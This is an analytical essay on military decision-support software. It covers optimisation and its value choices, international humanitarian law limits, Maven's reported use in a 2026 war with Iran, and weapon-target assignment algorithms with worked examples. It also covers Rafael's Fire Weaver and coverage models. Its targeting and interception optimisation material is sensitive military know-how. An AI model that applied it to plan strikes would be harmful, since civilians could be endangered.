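# Which military decisions AI can support well: calculable objectives and contextual legal judgements

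## What are decision-support systems, and what makes a decision fit for calculation?

A military decision-support system is software that informs a human decision by presenting information, making predictions or recommending options, but does not itself apply force. Examples include a digital map of known enemy positions, a program that calculates how far an aircraft can fly, and a model that forecasts what a bomb would do to the buildings around its target. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such software to the 1970s. Early versions followed intricate decision trees that people wrote by hand, while newer ones extract patterns from large datasets.

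Some of the decisions this software supports resemble problems in engineering or transport, such as how much fuel to send or which road to take. Others require someone to judge whether an attack would be lawful or wise. A computer can produce an answer in either case, so getting an answer does not show that calculation could settle the decision.

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) uses the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. With a decision-support system, a person must act on the output before a strike can happen. The code may be the same in both. Arthur Holland Michel points out in the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024) that the target-recognition and planning tools that now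 advise people could later perform the same functions inside an autonomous weapon.

He also holds that a person who does exactly what the software proposes has still made a decision. That seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't address how much thought went into the decision. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the word "support" with reservations because in some settings the software appears to diminish the human role.

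### Rules, optimisation and learning

Three techniques do most of the work, and they fail in different ways.

Rule-based software follows instructions written by a programmer. For example, a simple program can calculate an aircraft's range by multiplying its speed by its fuel and dividing by the fuel burnt per hour. An aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour with six tonnes of fuel, burning two tonnes an hour, has a range of 2,400 kilometres. The same inputs always give the same answer, and anyone can check it by hand. But rule-based software is rigid, and Holland Michel cites a US Army laboratory's observation that the systems of the 1980s became impossible to maintain once they contained too many rules.

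In optimisation, the programmer supplies an objective function, which is a formula that scores every possible option, and constraints, which are conditions an option must meet whatever its score. If *C* is the set of options that meet the constraints and *f* is the objective function, the program searches for the option *x* in *C* with the best score, *f*(*x*).

Suppose a supply convoy has three possible roads. One crosses a bridge too weak for its lorries, so a constraint removes it. The northern road takes 4 hours, with an expected loss of 2 vehicles to enemy fire. The southern road takes 7 hours, with an expected loss of half a vehicle. To compare them, someone has to state how many hours of delay are worth accepting to save one vehicle. Call that number *w*. The cost of the northern road is then 4 + 2*w*, and the cost of the southern road is 7 + 0.5*w*. If *w* is 1, the northern road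 wins by 6 to 7.5. If *w* is 3, the southern road wins by 8.5 to 10. The two roads tie at *w* = 2. Nobody can dispute the arithmetic, but no quantity of traffic data or threat data contains *w*. It expresses how much the commander cares about lorries and their crews compared with time. (Weapon-target assignment, the problem of dividing a limited stock of weapons among targets, is an optimisation problem of the same family.)

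Machine learning replaces handwritten rules with examples. To build a missile detector, engineers collect pictures with the missiles labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The model then scores a new object by how closely it resembles the labelled ones. Holland Michel warns that such systems may give different outputs for the same input. This is true of large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), which usually select words partly at random. It is less true of many image classifiers, which, once trained, give the same picture the same score every time. Both kinds raise his other concern, that it can be unclear why the system produced a given output and hard to predict what it will do in a new situation.

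Working products combine these techniques. Wood and colleagues describe one, MetaConstellation, made by the American data-analysis company Palantir, largely from the company's own account. Learned models detect vehicles in images and extract intelligence from text, human-written rules trigger alerts, and users type questions in plain English. A complaint about "AI" in such a product could refer to any of these parts, so Wood and colleagues want critics to name the system they mean.

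### Description, prediction and recommendation

Outputs can also be descriptive statements about what is there, predictive statements about something not directly observed or yet to happen, or prescriptive proposals for what to do. In an ICRC example of all three, the software may classify a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, predict with 85 per cent confidence that it is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommend a strike with long-range artillery.

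Each step is harder to check than the last. A clear photograph can confirm or refute the classification. The 85 per cent is meaningful only if tests have shown that about 85 in 100 such predictions are right, and whether the tank "poses a threat" depends partly on what the crew intends. The recommendation depends on a goal. If the artillery destroys the tank, that confirms that the strike worked but not that it was the best option, because nobody can observe what would have happened after waiting or sending a patrol instead.

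### From political aim to strike

A strike follows a long series of decisions, and software can help with any of them. Political leaders decide what the war is for. Commanders turn that purpose into military objectives and compare courses of action, which are candidate plans for which forces do what, where and when. If the plan they choose includes cutting the adversary's supply of shells, an ammunition depot at the edge of a town becomes a possible target.

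Staff then have to locate the depot, confirm what it is, and find out what surrounds it and who might defend it. Nadibaidze and colleagues list designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving among the stages of this work. Planners choose a weapon and a time, and a collateral damage estimate forecasts the harm to civilians and civilian objects. Someone with the authority then approves the strike. During the strike, staff watch for changes, such as civilians entering the area, that might require them to suspend or cancel it. Afterwards, analysts assess the result, and the commander may order a second attack or an investigation. All this can take weeks or months for a planned target, but only seconds in air defence.

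International humanitarian law, the law that governs how armed conflict is fought, applies throughout, and three of its rules matter most here:

- **Distinction:** attacks may target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives.
- **Precautions in attack:** those who plan and carry out an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or minimise civilian harm.
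- **Proportionality:** an attack is unlawful if its expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

A lawful attack may still be foolish. According to a commentator in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser judge whether the force could lawfully strike the target and a policy adviser judge whether it should.

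Mistakes carry over from one step to the next because later steps use the results of earlier ones. Holland Michel gives the example of a mapping system that shows a civilian building in the wrong place. All later analysis and planning for that area, including any damage estimate, then relies on the wrong location, even if the weapon calculation itself is flawless.

### Structured and unstructured decisions

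The idea that only some decisions suit calculation is older than the military debate. Herbert Simon, the American social scientist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, described it in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). He called a decision programmed to the extent that it is routine and the organisation has a definite procedure for it, and non-programmed to the extent that it is novel and no ready method exists. He treated these as the ends of a continuum. One of his examples of a non-programmed decision was Eisenhower's decision to launch the D-Day landings, though many of its components followed standard planning techniques.

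In *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971), G. Anthony Gorry and Michael Scott Morton replaced Simon's terms with "structured" and "unstructured", which moved attention from the organisation's habits to the problem itself. They used his three phases of a decision: noticing a problem, devising options, and choosing among them. A problem is structured if people can specify a method for all three phases, and semi-structured if they can do so for only some. Gorry and Scott Morton reserved the name "decision support systems" for software that helps with semi-structured and unstructured problems. The definition that Nadibaidze and colleagues adopt for military systems still uses this vocabulary, so the name has always implied a task that the software cannot finish alone.

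Holland Michel adds that users have trouble seeing the uncertainties, assumptions and biases in a system's output, and that this trouble grows as systems become more complex and as armed forces apply them to "less mathematically definable tasks". On this view, users will find it especially hard to question outputs for these less definable tasks, which most need a sceptical human reader.

Simon's test of routine needs to be modified before it is applied to war. A busy headquarters may have to judge the proportionality of dozens of attacks in a day. The work is repetitive and follows a procedure with forms, but the procedure does not determine whether an attack is proportionate. Such decisions can look programmed because they are frequent, even though only the paperwork is programmed. It is more useful to ask what a calculation would need in order to settle the decision.

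### Six conditions for calculation

An optimiser needs a single formula for its objective, and the people who will live with the result have to accept that formula as a fair statement of what they want. The American war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows why this is difficult. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that armed forces use targeting systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. In his view, these systems do not assess whether a faster pace of strikes leads to victory.

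A decision is better suited to calculation when staff can measure its outcome, for example by counting the lorries that arrive or the craters in a runway. Because they cannot count an adversary's willingness to negotiate, they use a stand-in, such as the number of command posts destroyed, and the software maximises the stand-in.

A decision fit for calculation has **known constraints**. A no-strike list with coordinates is easy to encode, though it protects only the places on it, at the coordinates it gives. "Do not alienate the coalition partner" is just as real a constraint, but nobody can tell a computer where the threshold lies.

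A model needs relevant data because it can fail when the situation differs from the one that produced its training examples. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) note in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They also doubt that software trained to find flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston would work well over Germany or Russia. The problem is worse in war because large wars are rare and an enemy has every reason to act in ways the training data doesn't cover.

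**Ground truth** is the known correct answer against which people can check an output. They can check a prediction of where a ballistic missile will land against where it actually lands. Models of whole battles mostly lack ground truth. Probasco and colleagues cite research that found few tactical or operational models had been adequately validated, other than those built on physics.

**Calculation needs value choices that someone has already made.** In the convoy example, that choice is *w*. If no one with authority has set it, a programmer's default will determine the result without anyone noticing. War on the Rocks describes a harder case, in which intelligence has found a commander responsible for many coalition deaths in a compound near a site of great cultural significance. He is in secret contact with a faction that is exploring a ceasefire, a strike would almost certainly end those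 talks, and he is about to disappear. The commentator concludes that no algorithm resolves this. A programmer could assign numbers to the talks, the site and the lives and add them up, but choosing those numbers would already decide whether to strike.

The proportionality rule depends on the word "excessive", which has no numerical threshold. The same commentator therefore overstates how well defined the law is by treating legality as the part of the problem with established rules to apply and policy as the open-ended part.

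These conditions can hold to different degrees, and for some parts of a decision but not others. In the attack on the depot, calculating the blast radius of a given bomb meets all of them fairly well. Estimating how many people will be within that radius on a Tuesday evening meets some of them. Judging whether their deaths would be excessive fails at least the last condition, and there is also no recorded set of correct answers to test that judgement against.

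Human judgement arguably fails the same conditions. A tired major has no ground truth about excessive harm either, and his standards may shift over the day, whereas software can at least be consistent. This is a good reason to give him calculated estimates of the things that can be estimated, but a weaker reason to let a score replace his judgement. Consistency is useful only if the standard being applied is right, and nobody can show that it is in this case.

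### The CSET framework

A commander deciding whether to switch on a decision-support system needs a practical framework. In 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published one that covers scope, data, and human-machine interaction.

Scope concerns what the tool is for and whether its users know it. A program that computes which ground a sniper can see from a given point has a narrow scope, so engineers can test it thoroughly. An all-purpose chatbot that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence and drafts plans has a broad scope, and Probasco and colleagues, in the earlier conference version of the framework, expect operators to use it for tasks that nobody has tested. Scope also covers the difference between predictions that follow from physical laws and predictions about people. Even the weather, which obeys well-understood physics and is recorded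 by instruments everywhere, is reliably predictable only about a week ahead.

More data will not remove all uncertainty about what people will do. Probasco and colleagues explain this with a coin toss. Enough tosses will establish that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, but the best guess about the next toss will still be wrong half the time. An enemy commander is harder to predict than a coin, because he can find out what his opponent expects and do something else.

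Under data, CSET asks whether the training data support the system's conclusions. Data about combat are scarce and skewed by sensor locations and deliberate deception. Traditional intelligence methods, which draw on a richer understanding of the context, can sometimes be more valuable. Under the third heading, CSET treats the operator and the software as a single system with its own weaknesses. These include automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it) and the ability of large language models to present false information confidently.

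CSET therefore recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which a unit may use a system. It also recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass examinations, that units be certified regularly, and that an officer responsible for AI record errors and harms, much as the services already record mishaps. This is sensible advice for checking whether a tool does its task, but it takes the commander's goal as given. A system could pass under all three headings and still serve a badly chosen objective.

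### The Maven Smart System in 2026

The best-documented American system now in use is the Maven Smart System. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 as an experiment to help analysts search drone footage. It has since become a general platform that Palantir developed and the government owns. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes software that combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts. Maven can also recommend actions. In a demonstration that Newsmax describes, it turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow, assessed the available weapons and other assets, and presented a commander with options.

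Use of the Maven Smart System has spread quickly. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

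American forces relied heavily on Maven in Iran. With its help, they and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor. Terrill, citing defence officials, gives a figure of more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours, and Harper reports an official count of 13,000 in 38 days. These figures count the targets struck, not how many of them the software proposed, how many of its proposals people rejected, or how many were mistaken. By July the American commander in the region was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to sources O'Connor cites second-hand, but the war was still going on in November.

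War on the Rocks reports that Maven ran Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic, and that the combination helped to generate and prioritise targets. Newsmax describes a more modest role for Claude, which was to let users work with Maven in ordinary language. A model that ranks targets poses very different risks from one that retrieves a document on request, and it is unclear from the published accounts which description is closer. The Pentagon has since changed suppliers, after Anthropic insisted on restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters in September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael said Maven users had since tried models including OpenAI's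 ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

It is also unclear how much human attention each strike received. War on the Rocks divides a day by 1,000 strikes and gets roughly 86 seconds per decision, but this assumes that decisions are made one at a time. Many officers work in parallel, and they may have prepared targets long before the war. According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on American television that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, planning labour has fallen from about four hours per strike to about 14 seconds. Sankar was speaking as a supplier, and planning is only part of the process. But no one can verify a target in 14 seconds, so targets must be verified at another stage, if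 they are verified at all.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor says it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, and cites media reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. According to Clubic, Sankar disputes that over-reliance on AI was a cause and thinks human error is likely. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the strike cannot yet be used as evidence for either account.

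Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine produced it. Shabibi (2026) attempted such a check for Maven's early years in *Maven's dawn*, a study of American strikes in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, and found no evidence that the software had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose when the software was introduced, but the timing alone does not show that the software caused the increase.

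## How does software match weapons to targets?

When several missiles are approaching, an air defender with a limited stock of interceptors has seconds to decide how many to fire at each one, a problem called weapon-target assignment. According to an annex to the ICRC report, software suits optimisation tasks like this because they often rest on "well-defined mathematical problems". Air defence is also one of the few military tasks in which people can check the answer soon afterwards, because an interceptor either hits the incoming missile or misses it.

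Research on it began with a paper that Alan Manne published in 1958, according to Kline, Ahner and Hill's survey *The Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*. The same mathematics serves attack as well as defence. An attacker gives each enemy target a value and tries to leave as little of that value standing as possible. (Where to put the launchers in the first place is a separate problem of coverage.)

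### The formula

*Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003), which appeared in a journal in 2007, gives the standard formula. Applied to incoming missiles, it reads:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_i V_i \prod_j (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ij} \le W_j \ \text{ for every } j, \quad x_{ij} = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

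*i* numbers the incoming missiles and *j* numbers the types of interceptor. $V_i$ is the value of whatever missile *i* will destroy if it gets through. $p_{ij}$ is the chance that one interceptor of type *j* stops missile *i*, so $1-p_{ij}$ is the chance that it misses. $x_{ij}$ is the number of interceptors of type *j* to fire at missile *i*, and $W_j$ is the number of that type in stock.

The exponent accounts for repeated shots. If one interceptor misses half the time, two will both miss a quarter of the time, provided the misses are independent. Π multiplies these chances across all types of interceptor, which gives the chance that missile *i* survives everything fired at it. Multiplying by $V_i$ gives the expected loss from that missile, and Σ adds up the losses for all the missiles. The software chooses only the $x_{ij}$, and people or other systems have to supply everything else.

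### Three interceptors and two missiles

Suppose one missile is heading for an airbase worth 10 and another for a power station worth 6. The defender has three identical interceptors, each with a 0.5 chance of a hit. Sending two at the airbase missile and one at the other leaves an expected loss of 10 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.5 = 5.5. The table gives the expected loss for every way of using all three interceptors, first with the power station worth 6 and then with it worth 12.

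| Interceptors at airbase missile | Interceptors at power-station missile | Expected loss, values 10 and 6 | Expected loss, values 10 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7.25 | 13.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.75 | 11.5 |

With the higher value for the power station, the software assigns the extra interceptor to defend it. The missiles, interceptors and hit probabilities are the same in both cases. Only the relative importance someone gives the airbase and the city's electricity has changed, and no sensor can measure that. People have to decide it, in practice before the attack, because there are only seconds to respond once it begins, too few to debate the question.

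The best allocation also depends on the objective. The ICRC annex describes the goal as the highest probability of destroying or neutralising all the targets, with the greatest efficiency. Taken literally, this differs from minimising expected loss because it ignores whether a missile is aimed at the airbase or the power station. Two-and-one and one-and-two rank equally under this objective, since each has a 37.5 per cent chance (0.75 × 0.5) of stopping both missiles.

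Interceptors also cost money and take time to replace. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) therefore adds weapon cost as a second objective. In the example with values of 10 and 6, the lowest expected loss is 16 with no interceptors, 11 with one, 8 with two and 5.5 with three. These four options form a Pareto frontier, which means that lowering either the expected loss or the weapon cost would raise the other. The software can calculate the frontier, but someone still has to decide whether reducing the expected loss by 2.5 is worth using the third interceptor.

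### Why the problem is hard

A large number of possible plans doesn't by itself make a matching problem hard. A defender who fires all 20 of its interceptors, each different, at 20 missiles can choose among 20²⁰ plans, or about 10²⁶. A computer that scored a billion plans a second would need more than three billion years to score them all. If each missile receives exactly one interceptor, more than two billion billion plans remain, but the Hungarian method, a classic algorithm for pairing things off, finds the best one easily. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the method's workload grows only with the cube of the number of interceptors or missiles.

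Matching is difficult when several interceptors can go to the same missile, because the value of each one then depends on which others go with it. Suppose two missiles threaten equally valuable places, and four interceptors have miss chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/6 against either missile. The expected loss is lowest when both missiles have the same chance of getting through. That happens when the 1/2 goes with the 1/6 and the 1/3 with the 1/4, since both products are 1/12. Finding the best plan therefore means splitting the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6 into two groups with equal products. This is easy with four numbers, but no known method is fast in every case when there are hundreds.

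In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that weapon-target assignment is NP-complete. Their result applies to the yes-or-no question of whether a plan exists with an expected loss below a given figure. Checking a proposed plan is quick, but a method that could always find such a plan quickly would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Most experts believe that no such method exists. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) describes the result more cautiously, saying that it shows the problem is "at least weakly" NP-complete. It also provides an efficient scheme that comes as close to the optimum as the user likes, but only when the number of targets is fixed.

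The proof soon affected practical work. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), written for the Reagan-era American missile-defence programme, cites it as the reason for using heuristics, methods that usually find a good plan but don't guarantee the best one.

### Greedy, exact and learned methods

The simplest heuristic, the greedy method, assigns interceptors one at a time, each where it reduces the expected loss most. In the example with values of 10 and 6, the first interceptor would save 5 at the airbase and 3 at the power station, so it defends the airbase. A second interceptor there would save only 2.5, so the next one defends the power station. The last would save 2.5 at the airbase and 1.5 at the power station, so it defends the airbase. This gives the airbase two interceptors and the power station one, which is the best plan. Ahuja and colleagues note that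 the greedy method always finds the optimum if all the weapons are identical.

The greedy method can go badly wrong when the weapons differ. Suppose two missiles each threaten something worth 10. Interceptor A has a 0.9 chance against the northern missile and 0.8 against the southern one, while interceptor B has a 0.8 chance against the northern missile and only 0.1 against the southern. The greedy method sends A north because that gives the largest expected saving, 9, and B then has to go south. The expected loss is 10, whereas sending A south and B north would reduce it to 4.

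This matters more as stocks become more varied. The US Army is pursuing a wider range of interceptors for its existing launchers, as Trevithick (2026) reports in *The Days Of Army Air Defense Systems Firing Just One Type Of Interceptor Are Ending*. A more varied stock gives commanders more options, but the simple method is then no longer guaranteed to find the best one.

Exact methods avoid checking every plan by ruling out whole groups of them. The main technique is branch and bound, in which the program divides the plans into branches and calculates a lower limit on the losses in each branch. In the original example, any plan that sends nothing at the power-station missile must lose at least 6. If the program has already found a plan that loses only 5.5, it can discard that branch without checking the plans in it.

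A good floor, or lower bound on the expected loss, is hard to compute because the formula multiplies probabilities. Manne's 1958 paper uses logarithms to turn the multiplication into addition, an idea he credited to George Dantzig, the founder of linear programming. An interceptor with a 0.5 chance of a hit adds one unit of "protection", and each unit halves the expected loss from the missile it targets. Ahuja and colleagues then replace the curve relating protection to expected loss with straight lines just beneath it, so that standard software can calculate a floor.

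For larger problems, the program starts with a good plan and improves it by swaps. For example, it may move one interceptor from missile A to missile B, another from B to C, and a third from C back to A, keeping the change if the total loss falls. It considers cycles involving up to eight targets. The table compares its results with those of the paper's most consistent exact method, on an ordinary desktop computer from 2003. The gap is how far a plan may fall short of the best possible one.

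| Weapons and targets | Exact method | Swap search | Gap for swap search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 6.6 seconds | under 0.001 seconds | 0% |
| 40 and 40 | 51 seconds | 0.015 seconds | 0% |
| 80 and 80 | 58,477 seconds | 0.16 seconds | 0.0003% |
| 200 and 200 | no result given | 1.1 seconds | 0.0008% |

Guaranteeing the best plan for 80 weapons and 80 targets took over 16 hours, which is too long to be useful during an attack. A plan that was almost as good took a sixth of a second. The difficulty also depends on more than size. With 80 weapons and 160 targets, another exact method needed only 0.06 seconds, probably because few targets then receive more than one weapon and the problem becomes close to pairing each weapon with a different target.

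Exact methods have improved since. *Weapon-target assignment problem* (Andersen, Pavlikov and Toffolo, 2022) describes a method that starts from a simplified version of the curve and corrects it as the search proceeds. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) claim in their title, *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, to solve large problems in seconds, which Ahuja and colleagues could do only approximately. Branch-price-and-cut methods begin with a small set of candidate building blocks, which here could be whole packages of weapons for single targets, and generate others only when they could improve the result.

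The Hungarian method needs the full table of costs in one place, or identical copies of it everywhere, which a jammed radio network may be unable to provide. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) describes a greedy method that runs across several agents and is designed to keep the number of messages between them low.

A learned method does most of its computation before the attack. Engineers simulate thousands of attacks and train a neural network either to copy an exact solver's plans or to reduce the expected loss by trial and error. The network can then propose a plan almost instantly. It doesn't guarantee a minimum plan quality, so nobody knows how far its plan is from the best one, and it may do badly against an attack unlike those in its training. This risk is easier to contain than in most uses of machine learning because software can score a finished plan in almost no time. It can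 score both the network's plan and the greedy plan, check them against the constraints, and recommend the better one.

Evolutionary algorithms start a new search for each problem, combining and altering the best plans in a large population. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) runs one on graphics processors and uses weapon-target assignment as a test case, since an answer is typically needed within a few seconds. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* uses a large language model to drive reassignment as an engagement changes. The priority of each target and its relevance to the mission are still entered as weights, so even with a more capable solver, someone still has to rank targets such as an airbase and a power station.

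### Legal limits as constraints

Once people have turned a legal limit into a definite instruction, it is easy to add to the calculation. Suppose the commander, on legal advice, has ruled out a second shot at the airbase missile because debris would fall over a crowded refugee camp. The programmer adds a constraint of at most one interceptor for that missile. The best remaining plan sends one interceptor to the airbase missile and two to the other, which raises the expected loss from 5.5 to 6.5.

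The software can therefore show the commander that the restriction raises expected loss by 1.0. That figure can help the commander decide, for instance, whether to move a launcher, but it isn't a reason to lift a restriction that the law requires.

Ahuja and colleagues say their algorithms need little change to handle upper or lower limits on how many weapons go to a target. In attack, an upper limit of zero prevents the software from assigning any weapons to a protected building, and a limit on one type of weapon can keep a large bomb away from a school while still allowing a smaller one. It's important to program such rules as constraints rather than as penalties in the score. If the penalty for hitting a protected building is 5 points, the optimiser will recommend hitting it whenever the military gain is worth 6.

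A constraint also has to be definite. "Do not fire into this area" works because someone has already decided where the area is and that nobody may fire into it. The proportionality rule sets no such fixed limit. A programmer could enter "expected civilian deaths must not exceed five", and the solver would apply that limit, but the number would be the programmer's choice rather than a legal requirement. Expected deaths are also difficult to estimate.

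A plan that meets every constraint may still fail to meet a legal requirement, because the software applies only the requirements that someone entered and uses only the data that reached it. American forces fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 even though it was on their no-strike list. The ICRC report also warns that planning tools that handle key constraints poorly may lead people to make decisions that conflict with humanitarian law or their own rules of engagement.

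### Fire Weaver

Some armed forces already buy tools that recommend a weapon for each target. One is Fire Weaver, which the Israeli company Rafael developed with the Israeli army's ground forces and the defence ministry, according to Aviation Week's *IDF Chooses Rafael's Fire Weaver*. It links sensors and weapons in a network, so a soldier who spots a target can pass its exact location to whoever is best placed to fire. The system's calculation uses each shooter's location, line of sight, effectiveness and remaining ammunition, according to EDR Magazine's *IDF chooses RAFAEL's FIRE WEAVER networked Sensor-to-Shooter system for its digitized battlespace*.

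Defense Update reports that the software checks every option against safety limits, keep-out zones, rules of engagement and "legal aspects". During a US Army assessment in 2021, it paired weapons with targets under preset rules that the commander controlled, according to Mönch's *Operational Assessment of Rafael Sensor-to-Shooter Solution*.

EDR Magazine adds that the system minimises collateral damage. Unlike a keep-out zone, which needs only a boundary, this requires someone to decide how much of a shot's effectiveness to give up for a given reduction in civilian harm, as in the convoy example.

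Janes, the defence publisher, reported in 2020 that a battalion command post must authorise each engagement and that the operators of both the sensor and the weapon must agree to fire. A Rafael representative said the sequence takes five seconds. That is long enough to notice that the wrong vehicle is in the sight, but it leaves little time to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Commanders must therefore make most of the legal judgements earlier, when they write the rules and draw the zones. These accounts come from the manufacturer or from trade publications, so they are better evidence of how Rafael designed the system than of how soldiers use it.

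### Where the answer goes wrong

Ahuja and colleagues conclude that weapon-target assignment is now "a well-solved problem". This is fair for the version they study, in which all the inputs are known and everything happens at once. Real data are classified, so they tested their methods on random numbers, with hit probabilities between 0.60 and 0.90. A gap of 0.0008 per cent measures how well the program solved the problem it was given, but the inputs can be wrong by much more than that. If an interceptor's true chance of a hit is 0.8 and the software uses 0.9, a miss is twice as likely as the software assumes, and the expected loss from each missile that faces a single interceptor is also twice as high as it assumes.

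Sometimes an error in the estimated chance of a hit makes the forecast wrong but doesn't change the best plan. If each of the three interceptors has a 0.3 chance of a hit instead of 0.5, it is still best to assign two to the airbase and one to the power station, although the expected loss rises from 5.5 to 9.1. Errors that differ between targets are worse because they can change which plan is best. If the missile aimed at the airbase can manoeuvre, and the true chance of hitting it is only 0.1 while the chance for the other missile remains 0.5, it is better to assign one interceptor to the airbase and two to the power station. The expected loss is then 10.5, compared with 11.1 under the original plan. Test firings can correct these estimates for a familiar missile, but not for one the defender has never seen.

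The formula also assumes that misses are independent. Two interceptors that rely on the same radar may both miss because the radar has lost the target. In the extreme case, where interceptors sent at the same missile either all hit or all miss, a second interceptor adds no protection, but the software would still count it as halving the danger.

Values can cause problems even when people agree on the ranking. The standard formula gives each missile a value, but commanders care about the places the missiles are aimed at. Hosein and Athans, in *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, study a version that gives values to those places instead. If two missiles are heading for the same airbase and either would destroy it, stopping only one saves nothing. A greedy program that considers one interceptor at a time therefore calculates no benefit from defending the airbase and may send every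 interceptor to protect something minor, even if all the interceptors are identical. Suppose there are two interceptors, each with a 0.5 chance of a hit, and the airbase is worth 10. Firing one at each missile would save 2.5 on average. If a third missile is heading for a shed worth 2, the greedy program fires both interceptors at that missile and saves 1.5 on average.

An adversary can also manipulate the software's inputs. If one decoy is added to the original two missiles and the software mistakes it for a missile aimed at something worth 10, the best plan appears to be one interceptor for each object. The true expected loss then rises from 5.5 to 8, even though the solver works correctly. Engineers can have the software weight each object by the chance that it is real, but decoys are designed to make that chance hard to estimate. The threat list itself often comes from another program.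 The ICRC report describes a chain in which one system identifies a threat, a second plans the response and a third selects the weapon, with fewer people in between to catch an error.

Finally, threats arrive over time. In the dynamic version of the problem, the defender fires in stages and sees the result of each before firing again. In the original example, the defender could fire one interceptor at each missile and keep the third until the radar shows what happened. If only one missile has survived, the defender fires the third interceptor at it. If both have, the defender fires at the one heading for the airbase. The expected loss falls from 5.5 to 4.75 with the same three interceptors, provided there is time to look and fire again.

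Waiting is harder to judge if more missiles may come. Suppose there is time for only one round of shots at the two missiles, but a third missile may follow, aimed at something worth 20. Firing all three interceptors now keeps the immediate loss at 5.5 but leaves none for the third missile. Holding one back raises the immediate loss to 8 but halves the expected loss from the third missile. The defender should fire all three if the chance of a third missile is below 25 per cent, and keep one in reserve if it is above. The software can calculate this threshold exactly, but someone has to estimate the chance itself, which depends on how many missiles the adversary has left and whether he intends to fire them. Test firings provide no data on either.

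## How does software position forces and compare plans?

The method for choosing where to put interceptor launchers is much the same as for radars, ambulances and rescue helicopters. A planner has a list of places that may need help, a list of possible bases, and fewer units than bases. Richard Church and Charles ReVelle gave the problem its standard form in *The Maximal Covering Location Problem* (1974). They count a place as covered if a unit can reach it within a fixed time, and look for the bases that cover the most demand:

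$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_i a_i y_i$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad y_i \le \sum_{j \in N_i} x_j \ \text{ for every } i, \quad \sum_j x_j = P, \quad x_j, y_i \in \{0,1\}$$

Here, $a_i$ is the demand at place *i*, such as its share of expected casualties. The number of units is *P*, and $x_j$ is 1 if a unit goes to base *j* and 0 if not. $N_i$ is the set of bases close enough to reach place *i* in time. $y_i$ is 1 if place *i* counts as covered, which the first constraint allows only if at least one base in $N_i$ has a unit.

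Suppose an army has one rescue helicopter and two possible bases. Places A, B and C account for 40, 30 and 30 per cent of expected casualties. The helicopter reaches A, B and C in 10, 15 and 50 minutes from base 1, and in 25, 25 and 30 minutes from base 2. The table compares the bases under five objectives.

| Objective | Base 1 | Base 2 | Better base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average time | 23.5 minutes | 26.5 minutes | 1 |
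| Shortest worst case | 50 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 |
| Most casualties reached within 20 minutes | 70% | 0% | 1 |
| Most casualties reached within 25 minutes | 70% | 70% | tie |
| Most casualties reached within 30 minutes | 70% | 100% | 2 |

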